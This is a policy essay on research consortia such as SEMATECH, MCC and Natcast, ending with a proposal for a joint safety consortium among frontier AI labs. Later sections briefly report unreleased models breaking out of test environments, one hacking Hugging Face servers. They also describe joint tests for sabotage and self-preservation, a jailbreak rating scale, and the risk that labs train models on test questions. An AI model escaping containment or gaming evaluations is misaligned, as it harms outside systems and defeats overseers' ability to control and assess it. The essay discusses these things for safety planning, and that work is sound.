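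Micron's reasons are less clear, because it was the only member that did not answer GAO's survey that year. It had complained earlier about Texas Instruments' partnership with Hitachi. Micron returned in 2007, but only to a SEMATECH programme for cutting the cost of each wafer and chip. A spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) that its goals were "better aligned for our business needs". That suggests the general programme had offered Micron too little, though the company might have judged it differently fifteen years earlier. Micron withdrew again in 2013, according to the Federal Register (2013).

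Other members had doubts too. During the 1992 debate over SEMATECH's funding, Tech Monitor reported that most members praised its technical work but only half said they were at least breaking even. Most of the unconvinced stayed anyway, perhaps partly for political reasons. The Los Angeles Times found executives who would admit only in private that SEMATECH had achieved little for the money. SEMATECH was one of the few things the industry had won from an administration that disliked industrial policy.

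SEMATECH could not easily replace the members it lost. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium, and most said they were too small to afford the minimum dues of $1 million a year. Five of the ten thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately, although their own companies had gained little from it. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to part of the programme.

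### Giving up federal money

Congress had expected to support SEMATECH for five years, through fiscal 1992, but had not said how it would decide whether to stop. DARPA proposed giving the consortium $80 million in 1993. After that, it would spend $80 million a year on whichever chip-making projects best met the Defense Department's needs, and SEMATECH would have to compete for the money with universities and individual companies. SEMATECH's managers objected that this would favour research that members could not use for ten years over research they could use in two or three. The congressional committees sided with SEMATECH and recommended another $100 million.

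GAO listed several tests that Congress could use to end the funding:

- **Parity with Japan.** Congress would ask whether American chip makers had caught up in equipment, costs and yields, and whether SEMATECH's planned projects still promised a high return.
- **Jobs.** Funding would continue only if it was likely to keep or create American manufacturing jobs, which GAO admitted would be hard to establish.
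- **A falling share.** The government would pay less than half, and a little less each year.
- **A large member's departure.** Funding would continue until one of the largest members left because it was no longer getting enough benefit.

SEMATECH's own officials suggested the last test. It relies on a company's judgement of its own interests, which is hard to fake, but it would end public support just as the consortium lost one of its biggest contributors. Gradually reducing the public share of funding is safer because members find out over time how much they are willing to pay.

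Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, by what Flamm and Wang describe as mutual agreement. American chip makers had recovered by then, and the remaining members went on to pay more than before. They could do this because they already paid half the cost and ran the programme themselves. A consortium funded entirely by the federal government would have had to replace all its income at once.

### Foreign members and a change of purpose

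SEMATECH began as a consortium for American companies. In 1988 it turned away the Japanese chip maker NEC, although NEC had a factory in the United States. SEMATECH started working with foreign companies in 1995, on the move to larger wafers. The end of federal funding removed the main political reason to exclude them from the rest of its research.

In 1998 Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) joined ten American companies in a new subsidiary, International SEMATECH. It worked on lithography, industry standards, manufacturing methods, and environmental and safety problems. *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH* (Dunn, 1998) reported an estimate that dues would average $5.3 million per member. Samsung and LG did not join because they lacked the money.

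Foreign members brought in dues and gave the consortium more influence over suppliers, which sold to chip makers everywhere. But they also changed its purpose, and some older members lost interest. Motorola, which reportedly paid about $20 million a year, gave the required two years' notice of its departure in 1998. According to Tech Monitor, Motorola said SEMATECH's priorities had changed with the new members. National Semiconductor had left the year before. Compaq, which had acquired Digital Equipment and its membership, was likely to leave too, and SEMATECH had to persuade Conexant and Lucent to stay.

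Part of the trouble was that members were willing to share research on too few subjects. They spent far more on their own research than on SEMATECH's and still would not reveal their process technology to competitors. The same reluctance had forced SEMATECH to change its plans in 1989. At that time it could turn to helping American equipment suppliers, which badly needed it, but by 1998 they had largely recovered.

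### Albany and absorption

Hynix (formerly Hyundai's chip business) and STMicroelectronics (formerly SGS-Thomson), two of the five foreign companies, left at the end of 2002. They had contributed perhaps $20 million of a $140 million budget, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Two firms leave International SEMATECH* (2003). If members had supplied the whole budget, the remaining ones would have had to pay about 17 percent more to replace that money. Higher dues could have driven out others.

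SEMATECH avoided this by finding money elsewhere. It expected to spend more than $150 million in 2003 because it was sharing research in Albany, New York, and other places that had their own funding. That January it formed a partnership with the University at Albany, and in 2007 it moved its headquarters there with support from New York State.

The move to Albany gave SEMATECH access to an expensive research plant that its members did not have to build. But SEMATECH's budget could now grow while companies were leaving, so the budget was no longer a measure of how much members valued the research. SEMATECH had shown in 1996 that companies would pay for it without federal money, but in Albany it came to depend on public money again, this time from a state that wanted to attract jobs.

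The industry was also concentrating in fewer companies. SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* passed on an unconfirmed report that Intel, the largest contributor, had left, and expressed doubt that SEMATECH could survive without it. The post noted that TSMC and Samsung were by then investing more than Intel in new plant and equipment. Companies that invest this much have less need for a consortium because they can work directly with suppliers, yet their departure does the most damage to a consortium whose dues depend on size.

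One of SEMATECH's last membership notices, in the Federal Register (2015), listed ten companies that had withdrawn. They included Qualcomm, Renesas, United Microelectronics and LSI Corporation, the successor to the first founding member to leave. The software company Silvaco also withdrew, only two years after joining. SUNY Polytechnic absorbed what remained of SEMATECH in 2015. The Critical Materials Council, in which chip makers share information about the supply and quality of materials, survived separately by moving to the consulting firm TECHCET.

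### How MCC ran down

MCC had four chief executives in its first twelve years, and each offered members something different. Inman offered long-range research until he left, as planned, in 1986. Dove then offered shorter projects, and Fields offered spin-off companies. McRary, who arrived in 1994, offered a return to borrowing researchers from members. Each change addressed a real complaint, but a company that had joined for one version of MCC might have little use for the next.

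Falling income made it harder for MCC to start again. Texas Monthly reported that Dove spent most of his time persuading old members to stay and looking for new ones, and that little money was left for new research. Government contracts kept MCC's researchers employed, but the agency paying for the research chooses the problem, so the work may not help the companies that own the laboratory.

By the early 1990s MCC's directors were worried enough to hold a series of special meetings. Larry Hollatz, who represented Advanced Micro Devices, said they were concerned about shrinking revenue. Russ McNaughton of 3M thought MCC was losing good people to its venture subsidiary. Fields resigned in March 1994, saying he wanted more time with his family.

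McRary wanted to study a subject and line up members before spending much money on it. Several companies had asked for research on speech recognition, for example, but McRary asked what difference a few million dollars from MCC would make when others in the United States had already spent hundreds of millions. The subjects that most interested MCC's members were often the ones where others were spending far more, which was a serious problem for a consortium with shrinking revenue.

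McRary's plan revived MCC only briefly, and in 2000 the board voted to dissolve it. MCC had tried several ways to make its research more useful, but it never found a subject on which most of its members needed research they could not get elsewhere.

### Two bodies that lasted longer

The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) began in the same year as MCC and has outlasted it by more than 25 years. The chip makers' trade association sponsored it, and its first chairman was Erich Bloch, a vice president of IBM. According to the Computer History Museum's *1978*, a history of research consortia, SRC supported university research for more than 30 years and developed initiatives such as the international technology roadmap. University research is usually far from members' products, so members risk few secrets by sharing it. It also trains graduates whom members can hire, so a company can benefit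 from a project even if it never uses the result.

The Flemish government set up IMEC, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, in 1984. It has its own clean rooms and permanent researchers. Chip makers and equipment suppliers from many countries pay to join particular programmes and send engineers to work in them. IMEC receives a regular grant from the Flemish government but earns most of its income from companies.

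| | MCC | SEMATECH | SRC | IMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to members | $250,000 to $1 million for shares, plus subscriptions to projects | At first $1 million to $15 million a year | Dues that support university research | Fees for the programmes a company joins |
| Closeness to products | Distant at first, closer later | Close | Distant | Usually some years ahead of mass production |
| Outside threat | Japan's Fifth Generation project | Japanese chip makers | Japanese chip makers at first | No single rival |
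| Public money | None at first, almost 40% by the mid-1990s | About half until 1996; New York State support later | Federal partners in some programmes | A regular regional grant |
| Outcome | Dissolved in 2000 | Absorbed in 2015 | Lost over two-thirds of its staff after December 2025 | Still operating |

A low price did not keep members together. Joining MCC could cost a company less than SEMATECH's highest annual fee, yet SEMATECH lasted longer. Consortia also lasted with both near-term and long-term research. About 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money supported projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, while SRC lasted with work much further from commercial use. SRC's members knew they were supporting universities and training future employees, whereas some of MCC's members expected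 products from research that was years away from producing any.

A foreign threat helped start these consortia but could not sustain them. By the time SEMATECH's members raised their contributions in the late 1990s, Japan was less of a threat, and the rising cost of new technology had become a better reason to cooperate. IMEC relied on that reason from early on. Because it accepted companies from many countries, it did not have to change its purpose when one country's industry recovered.

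Public money can support a consortium for decades if it is steady and pays for only part of the work. A large award that the government can withdraw is riskier. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded SRC $285 million to run an institute on digital twins, computer models that track a real factory or machine. More than 100 companies and universities registered as members. In December the department cancelled the award because it did not fit the new administration's priorities. The institute closed in February 2026 and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees, according to GAO. SRC had survived for more than forty years, but it had hired people for a programme that its members could not or would not continue without the award.

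### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), the largest recent attempt to repeat SEMATECH, has also depended on federal money. Congress ordered its creation in a defence law for fiscal 2021, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for it and related research programmes. CSIS considered the NSTC the part of the Act that most resembled SEMATECH and urged the government to copy SEMATECH's industry leadership, flexible grants and use of engineers on loan.

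The Commerce Department chose a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run the centre. Under agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025, Natcast would receive up to $7.4 billion. SEMATECH's first five-year budget had been about $1 billion, half of it from members. Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned three research facilities. A former Commerce official told the American Institute of Physics that the facilities were meant to bridge the gap between university experiments and a company's production line. One facility, in the Albany complex where SEMATECH had spent its last years, would initially cost up to $825 million and give members access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits.

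In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the agreement void. The Department of Commerce said the Biden administration had created Natcast illegally, and Lutnick argued that officials should have set up the centre inside the department. In its letter to Natcast, the Department of Commerce (2025) also objected to the payment terms, which gave Natcast its money in advance, every year and whenever it reached certain milestones. The department complained that this was an attempt to remove its discretion over the funds.

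Commerce officials also told GAO that they had changed the programme to fit the current administration's priorities, so the dispute was about policy as well as law. A court might have rejected the department's legal argument, but Natcast could hardly wait for a ruling, because virtually all its money came from the agreement. It laid off its entire staff and stopped work in September 2025. The government recovered most of what it had paid, but lost $64.1 million to closing costs such as leases.

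SEMATECH was better protected than Natcast against a change of government. Its members had founded it in August 1987, four months before Congress authorized any money, so it was hard to argue that federal officials had created it. The Defense Department paid in instalments and only matched what members had already contributed, so it could limit its risk without running the consortium. Natcast had many members, but they had not yet invested enough to keep it going.

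Under a charter of April 2026, the Commerce Department plans to run the NSTC itself, with companies and other federal agencies as members. But as of May, Commerce had not approached the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation about taking part. GAO reported in August that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and estimated that the change meant losing two years or more of planning time. Commerce agreed to GAO's recommendation that it write such a plan and timetable within a year.

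Meanwhile the department has been investing the research money in individual companies. By June 2026 it had awarded $900 million to xLight, SandboxAQ and I-Pulse, and the government will receive shares in return. These investments may produce useful technology, but they do not replace a consortium where competitors work together, because a company that owns its results has no obligation to share them with rivals. As of August 2026, the United States had a charter for a new chip consortium, but the consortium was not operating.

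### What lasting cooperation had in common

The consortia that lasted longer could change their research without losing most of their members. William Spencer thought SEMATECH's changing objectives were arguably one of its strengths, and CSIS argues that companies could make those changes because they managed the programme. MCC also changed direction often, but usually because members were already leaving. SEMATECH's shift to equipment worked better because most of the large members wanted it, though LSI Logic and Harris left over it.

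Letting companies drop part of the work and keep the rest also helped. IMEC's partners can choose among programmes, and Micron returned to SEMATECH for one programme after it had rejected its work as a whole. But choice alone was not enough, since MCC had offered it from the beginning. A consortium also needs some work that nearly every member will support, or each departure leaves another project short of money.

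The most important condition was probably that no single funder could close the consortium by leaving. SEMATECH survived the loss of federal money because its members could replace it, but it became more fragile as it came to rely on fewer large companies and on New York State. Natcast depended on one government department. A consortium can test itself by working out what it would cut if its largest contributor left. If it would have to cut nearly everything, it needs more contributors or a smaller programme.

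### When closing can be a success

Long life isn't always the right goal for a consortium. Japan's VLSI project ended after four years, and its members went back to developing products separately. American executives admired the project enough to copy it, and nobody held its closure against it. Some sceptics in the mid-1990s thought MCC should also declare success and close, since it had drawn attention to Austin and encouraged other companies to form consortia. Its supporters replied that closing would waste everything it had learned from its mistakes. This was a weak reason to continue, because other consortia could use those lessons without MCC, and SEMATECH was already more successful than MCC at borrowing engineers from its members.

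By its founders' standard, SEMATECH could have closed in 1996, because American companies had regained the lead in chips and their suppliers had recovered in most kinds of equipment. Members had good reasons to continue, since they were willing to pay for the work themselves. But the later consortium had different members and a different purpose, so its end in 2015 does not undo whatever it achieved in its first decade.

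Closing counts as a success if members have solved their shared problem, or if someone else can now solve it more cheaply. MCC's chip-design programme met the second condition once companies began selling better software, so stopping it then was sensible even though the research had failed. Natcast met neither condition because it closed before its facilities could open.

A planned closing also lets members keep what is still useful. Chip makers still needed to discuss their materials after SEMATECH's decline, and moving the Critical Materials Council to TECHCET let them do so without supporting a whole consortium. When members join, they can agree on who will take over the standards, test data and equipment if they decide to close the consortium.

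## Planning joint research among AI labs

AI labs already cooperate on safety, but mostly by writing guidelines, exchanging warnings and paying outsiders to do research. They have nothing like SEMATECH's plant in Austin, where engineers from rival companies worked on the same machines. Whether they should build something similar depends on what their current arrangements lack and how closely their situation resembles the chip makers'.

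### What the labs already do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit funded by members' fees, with a board of members' representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. SEMATECH's early budget was more than sixty times larger, even before adjusting for inflation.

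The Forum's founders planned to coordinate research on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and to build a public library of safety tests, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. In practice the Forum has mainly published guidance, such as a paper on when a model's abilities in biology call for stronger safeguards. Its latest work is standard-setting, with a little research to test the standard. The proposed standard is a rating scale for jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The scale combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and will check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, according to its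 *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

Most of the Forum's research money goes through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropists set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams and regulators can use the same questions, so each lab does not have to write its own.

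The AI Safety Fund has been slow to award grants. It requested second-round proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, but did not award the grants until November 2025. The closure of the Meridian Institute, which ran the fund until mid-2025, may have caused part of the delay. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

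The Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to attack or steal them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that all six members take part (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and the Forum has used them to develop test data. The agreement supplies material for research and standard-setting, though it is neither. Felstead noted that the Forum had published very little about how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot easily judge how useful it is.

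In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in simulated situations that invited misuse, flattery, sabotage or self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse. The two companies published their findings at the same time, including those that reflected badly on OpenAI. Customers were already using these models, so the tests came too late to affect their release. Felstead suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that fear of regulators might have kept unreleased models out of the exercise.

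### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies modeled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

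Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which plan to set up an AI safety organization, first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, which relayed reporting by The Information. The companies then went ahead without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers have to join it by law.

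The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a tentative name) would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. These tasks are standard-setting, but the Authority would also do research if it developed and ran its own tests. The working group had not decided whether it would. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources.

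The latest detailed reports date from late September 2026, when the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they were still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had set out how the Authority would enforce its rules.

### The case for more joint research

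Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called for a "SEMATECH for AI" in *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum. He argues that the market supplies too little basic AI research, including work on alternatives to large language models and on tests of what models can do. Labs, universities and non-profits also repeat one another's work. A consortium could pay once for research they all need, bring together very good researchers for a mission they care about, and publish the results so non-members benefit too.

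Frazier wants the government to help companies coordinate without choosing winners or managing the research. Companies would have to commit their own money, which would discourage projects they did not believe in. The consortium would have a narrow scope and close once it finished its work. These conditions match much of what seems to have helped SEMATECH.

His evidence about SEMATECH's returns is weaker. He repeats the misleading comparison of Intel's $300 million in savings with a single year's dues. He also cites a return of $1.40 to $2.80, presumably for each dollar invested, without naming the economists behind it. But his argument about AI does not depend on these figures, because shared tests can save money even if SEMATECH saved less than he reports.

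Felstead starts from the race between labs. A lab that expects its rivals to cut corners has a reason to shorten its own safety work, even if it would prefer everyone to be careful. Joint research can reduce this pressure because labs that rely on one another's work have a stake in its quality. Labs can also find more problems by working together. Researchers who test only their own company's models may share its blind spots, and a lab that has never had a particular kind of accident can learn from one that has. Labs with less computing power could run long tests on shared machines instead of skipping them.

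Felstead sees a place for the Forum but thinks direct work between labs can go deeper, because researchers can exchange technical knowledge and their companies can make binding commitments. He suggests, among other things, that labs jointly build models purely for testing. Like SEMATECH's test chips from Hewlett-Packard, these models would not be commercial products, so labs could study dangerous behaviour in them without revealing how they built their own models.

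### Reasons for doubt

Frazier's consortium would cover both research that labs can share and research they compete on. A successful alternative to large language models could be worth more than anything else a lab owns, so members would probably keep their best ideas to themselves. The leading labs also compete closely and can raise large sums. Under those conditions, a joint venture in the model by Brunner and colleagues tries fewer approaches than separate firms would. SEMATECH's members were catching up with Japanese factories, so they knew that better methods existed. Nobody knows which new kind of AI will work, so reducing the number of attempts would be risky.

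Felstead's proposal requires less of the labs commercially but depends more on their commitment to safety, which has weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety promises. The institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, do not belong to the Forum. A consortium of the Forum's members could therefore improve safety at the labs that already do the most about it and have little effect on the others.

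Rivalry may limit cooperation more than the law does. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to its Claude models over violations of its terms of service before the two companies published their joint exercise. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls antitrust fears a central obstacle but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may matter too. Its writers had advised the sponsors of S. 5105, the proposed antitrust exemption, so they had a reason to stress the legal obstacle.

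Other companies suspect the largest labs of using safety to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused them of forming a "cartel" and asked whose interests the new rules would serve. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have a similar worry about the Standards Authority, because they may have little say in standards that later apply to them. Someone who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organization to answer public concern without solving anything.

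These doubts are strong reasons not to pool research on new kinds of AI. They are weaker objections to shared safety tests, which require less trust and which outsiders can use. They also suggest judging a consortium by the work it finishes, since making an announcement takes its members almost no effort.

### How the labs compare with SEMATECH's members

| | SEMATECH's members | Frontier AI labs |
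|---|---|---|
| Outside threat | Japanese firms were taking their sales | Chinese labs copy their models, but accidents come from their own |
| Shared suppliers | Struggling American equipment makers | Very strong chip makers and small independent evaluators |
| Separating joint work from competition | Fairly easy once they chose equipment | Easy for some safety work and hard for the rest |
| Staff mobility | Some returning engineers left for competitors | Researchers move between labs for very high pay |
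| Speed | About two years between planned phases | Major changes within months |
| Number of firms | 14, with about 80 percent of American capacity | Six in the Forum, with several rivals outside |
| Main beneficiaries | Members and their customers | Often people who never deal with the labs |

The closest equivalent to the Japanese threat is distillation by Chinese labs. In testimony quoted by Just Security, the Forum's director said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. Every leading American lab loses from this, so it is a natural subject for cooperation. Yet the director said that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter it.

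Accidents give AI labs a weaker reason to cooperate than Japanese competition gave American chip makers. When a Japanese firm won a customer, an American chip maker lost a sale. A lab may gain customers when a competitor's model misbehaves, although a serious accident could also bring new rules for all the labs.

SEMATECH became more useful when it shifted its focus to its members' suppliers, but the labs' chip suppliers do not need help. Felstead describes TSMC, which makes advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the lithography machines, as near monopolies. The labs' weakest common suppliers are the independent organizations that test models, such as SecureBio, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, all of which have received money from the AI Safety Fund. These evaluators need computing power and access to unreleased models, much as small equipment makers needed a clean room. Labs that would never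 exchange training methods could still use the same evaluator and tell it where its tests fall short.

Some safety projects are easier to separate from competition than others. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons reveals little about how a lab built the model. But a test of how long a model can work without supervision also measures something customers pay for, so labs may use the test to improve their products. Research that makes models more reliable for customers is even harder to share.

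Staff mobility makes sharing both easier and riskier. Researchers who change employers take general knowledge with them, so some results leak anyway. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, high spillovers make coordinated research more valuable. But a lab that lends its best people to a consortium gives its competitors a chance to meet and recruit them. Felstead cites Meta's hiring of a researcher from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million.

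AI also advances quickly, which leaves less time to organize a consortium. The leading models scored about 60 percent on a well-known software engineering test at the start of 2025 and about 80 percent a year later, according to Meserole. The AI Safety Fund spent most of that year choosing its second group of grantees. A consortium working at that pace could deliver tests that were already too easy for the leading models.

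The small number of labs should make agreement easier, but it makes SEMATECH's blind benchmarking harder to copy. With only six labs, an engineer could often guess which lab each anonymous figure came from.

The most important difference is probably who benefits. A chip maker that helped improve an etching machine saved money on its own wafers. If a shared test stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen, most of the people it protects will never pay the lab. Labs therefore have reason to spend too little, and their willingness to keep paying dues would be weaker evidence of the consortium's value than it was at SEMATECH. This strengthens the case for public money, but President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", so a new consortium should be able to survive without public money.

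### Choosing the work

Suppose six labs want a consortium for shared evaluations, incident data and containment testing. Containment means keeping an AI agent from reaching systems outside its test environment. The table applies the four questions about precompetitive research from MCC's and SEMATECH's experience to this work and, for comparison, to Frazier's search for new kinds of AI.

| Proposed work | Would members give up knowledge they compete on? | Could they still compete afterwards? | Who would use the result? | Would one lab do it alone? |
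|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluations | Little, if outsiders write the tests | Yes | Safety teams before each release | Yes, but others would repeat the work |
| Incident data | Some, unless the consortium removes details | Yes | Safety and security teams | No, since it has only its own incidents |
| Containment testing | Some details of internal security | Yes | Teams that train and test agents | Yes, but it would miss others' failures |
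| New kinds of AI | A great deal | Perhaps not | Whoever reached the market first | Yes |

Containment is a good first topic for joint research because more than one lab has had trouble with it. Unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside computer systems over the internet, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. During one evaluation, an OpenAI model hacked into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

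Containment testing could follow the procedure that SEMATECH used to find weak points in machines:

1. Engineers build a reference environment similar to those in which the labs test agents.
2. They give an agent a task that would be easier to finish if it broke out.
3. They repeat this thousands of times with different tasks and models, and record every attempt to leave.
4. They find the weakness behind each escape, repair it and run the tests again.
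5. Each lab makes the same repair in its own environment.

Pooling the runs helps because escapes may be rare. If the chance of an escape is p on each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A lab that sees no escapes in 1,000 runs can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent. If six labs each do 1,000 runs in the same environment and see none, the limit falls to 0.05 percent. The pooled result would still be only a start, because a lab that ran 100,000 tasks a day could have up to 50 escapes a day at that rate. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the labs' models are equally likely to escape. Since models differ, the consortium should report results for each one as well as the total.

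The consortium should collect data on near misses as well as incidents that caused harm, because there will be more near misses to learn from. A Forum brief on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting, in which companies usually inform an authority after the event, from incident response, in which the parties contain the damage as it happens. The consortium should study incidents afterwards to find common causes, rather than take on either of these tasks, and leave urgent warnings to the Forum's existing channel.

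The Standards Authority could later decide which of the consortium's tests to make mandatory for labs, but it should remain separate from the consortium. SEMATECH's members were buyers of the machines it tested, so they gained when a test exposed a weak one. AI labs that had to pass their own consortium's tests would have a reason to make those tests easier.

### Filing and control

The consortium should be a non-profit, like SEMATECH, and file under the 1984 Act to limit the damages its members might owe. Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could fit the Act's definition of a joint venture. Just Security objects that the filing procedure rarely suits AI security work, because researchers need to exchange information quickly and without formal contracts. This is a fair objection to relying on the Act for urgent warnings, but it applies less to a consortium, whose members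 sign one agreement at the start and can then work within the scope of the notice they filed.

That notice should describe all three kinds of work, and members should file again when they add a new kind or the membership changes, as MCC did. They should also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they test unreleased models. The answer may take months, so they can begin by testing public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

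Their agreement should leave each lab free to release its models and run its own research, and should forbid discussion of release dates, prices and customers. If a test finds a serious danger in several models, each lab would receive the result and decide for itself what to do. The smog case and *Buist v. Anthropic*, the lawsuit over the labs' alleged agreement to slow down, show why. This rule prevents a coordinated pause, which Felstead thinks could be the most useful safety measure. Labs that want a pause should seek a law or an exemption instead of hiding it in a research programme.

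Senior technical people should choose the projects. GAO credited much of SEMATECH's success to active oversight by members' senior executives. By contrast, four of the six people on the Forum's board have policy or public affairs titles, which suits an organization that writes guidance but not one that runs a laboratory. Each lab should therefore appoint its head of safety research or someone of similar rank.

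Outsiders should hold about a third of the votes in an AI research consortium. SEMATECH gave its government funder no votes and its suppliers one seat, which was reasonable when members bore most of the harm from a bad decision. The public would bear much of the harm if an AI consortium avoided awkward subjects. Independent evaluators could fill some of the outside seats, but they should not vote on their own contracts.

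### What members would pay

The table applies SEMATECH's dues formula (1 percent of sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million) to six members, ranging from a start-up to very large labs. The revenue figures are assumptions because AI revenues change quickly.

| Assumed annual AI revenue | Members | Dues per member without a cap | Dues per member with the cap | Capped dues as a share of revenue |
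|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | 2 | $100 million | $15 million | 0.15% |
| $50 billion | 2 | $500 million | $15 million | 0.03% |
| **Total dues** | **6** | **$1,211 million** | **$71 million** | |

The cap takes effect at $1.5 billion of revenue, so the leading labs would all pay the maximum, and no member would supply more than about a fifth of the budget. Without the cap, the two largest members in the table would supply 83 percent of the money, and losing one of them would cut the budget by about two-fifths.

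Even the capped total is more than twenty times the Forum's revenue in 2025. Adjusting the $15 million cap for inflation since the late 1980s would raise it to roughly $40 million and bring in about $171 million a year. The consortium should start with the lower cap because it will need time to find good projects. It should also let members give computing power on top of their dues, much as IBM and AT&T gave SEMATECH chip technology. Hassabis expected large-scale testing to need a lot of computing power, so these gifts could matter as much as the cash.

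Members would have to agree on what counts as AI revenue. Google uses its models in its own products, as IBM used its own chips, so counting only its sales of AI services would understate its stake in AI. The cap on contributions makes the definition less important, because a company of Google's size would pay the maximum under almost any definition.

Small companies need a cheaper way to join, such as the associate membership that GAO suggested for SEMATECH. An AI start-up could pay a small fee to use the tests and contribute incident reports, without a vote on the budget. This would partly address Cohere's complaint.

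About half the budget should go to independent evaluators, close to the 53 percent that SEMATECH planned to spend outside the consortium in 1990. If the government contributes, it should match members' dues in instalments, as the Defense Department did, and reduce its share on a published timetable. Members should never repeat Natcast's mistake of committing to salaries or buildings that they could not pay for without government money.

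### Staff and publication

Members should lend the consortium about half its technical staff, and the consortium should employ the rest. Loaned staff made up a larger share at SEMATECH, about 60 percent in 1992, but an AI consortium needs enough permanent employees to be able to report bad news about any member. Loans of six to twelve months would suit AI better than the two years that many engineers spent in Austin, because a researcher away that long would return to very different models.

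The consortium should refuse candidates whom a lab can easily spare, as Inman did at MCC, but it should then ask the labs for better ones instead of hiring almost everyone from outside. A promise among labs not to recruit one another's assignees could break antitrust law, so each lab should instead offer its own assignees a promotion or a bonus for returning, as Spencer recommended after his time at SEMATECH.

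No member should have a veto over publication, which each carmaker allegedly had in the smog case. The consortium could publish results 90 days after it finishes a test, so that labs have time to fix any problems it found. OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, have already published unfavourable results about each other.

Publishing some details would help an attacker. For biological tests, the Forum has proposed making some results public, sharing some with trusted experts and keeping some private. The consortium could use the same three levels, but a panel of outsiders should assign them, because a lab might otherwise hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Non-members should receive finished tests at the same time as members. SEMATECH's one-year delay gave companies a reason to join, but a safety test does less good if some labs have to wait for it.

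The consortium should keep part of each test secret even from members, since a lab could train its model on the questions. If a model scores much better on the questions its developer has seen than on similar hidden ones, the developer has probably prepared it for the test.

### Measures and an end date

Members should record a baseline before the joint work begins. Three months would be enough in such a fast-moving field. For each kind of work, the consortium could then measure something that members would find difficult to manipulate:

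- **Evaluations:** how often a shared test finds a serious problem that the lab's own tests missed, and whether the lab changes the model before release.
- **Incident data:** how many days pass between one lab's report and the last member's repair of the same weakness.
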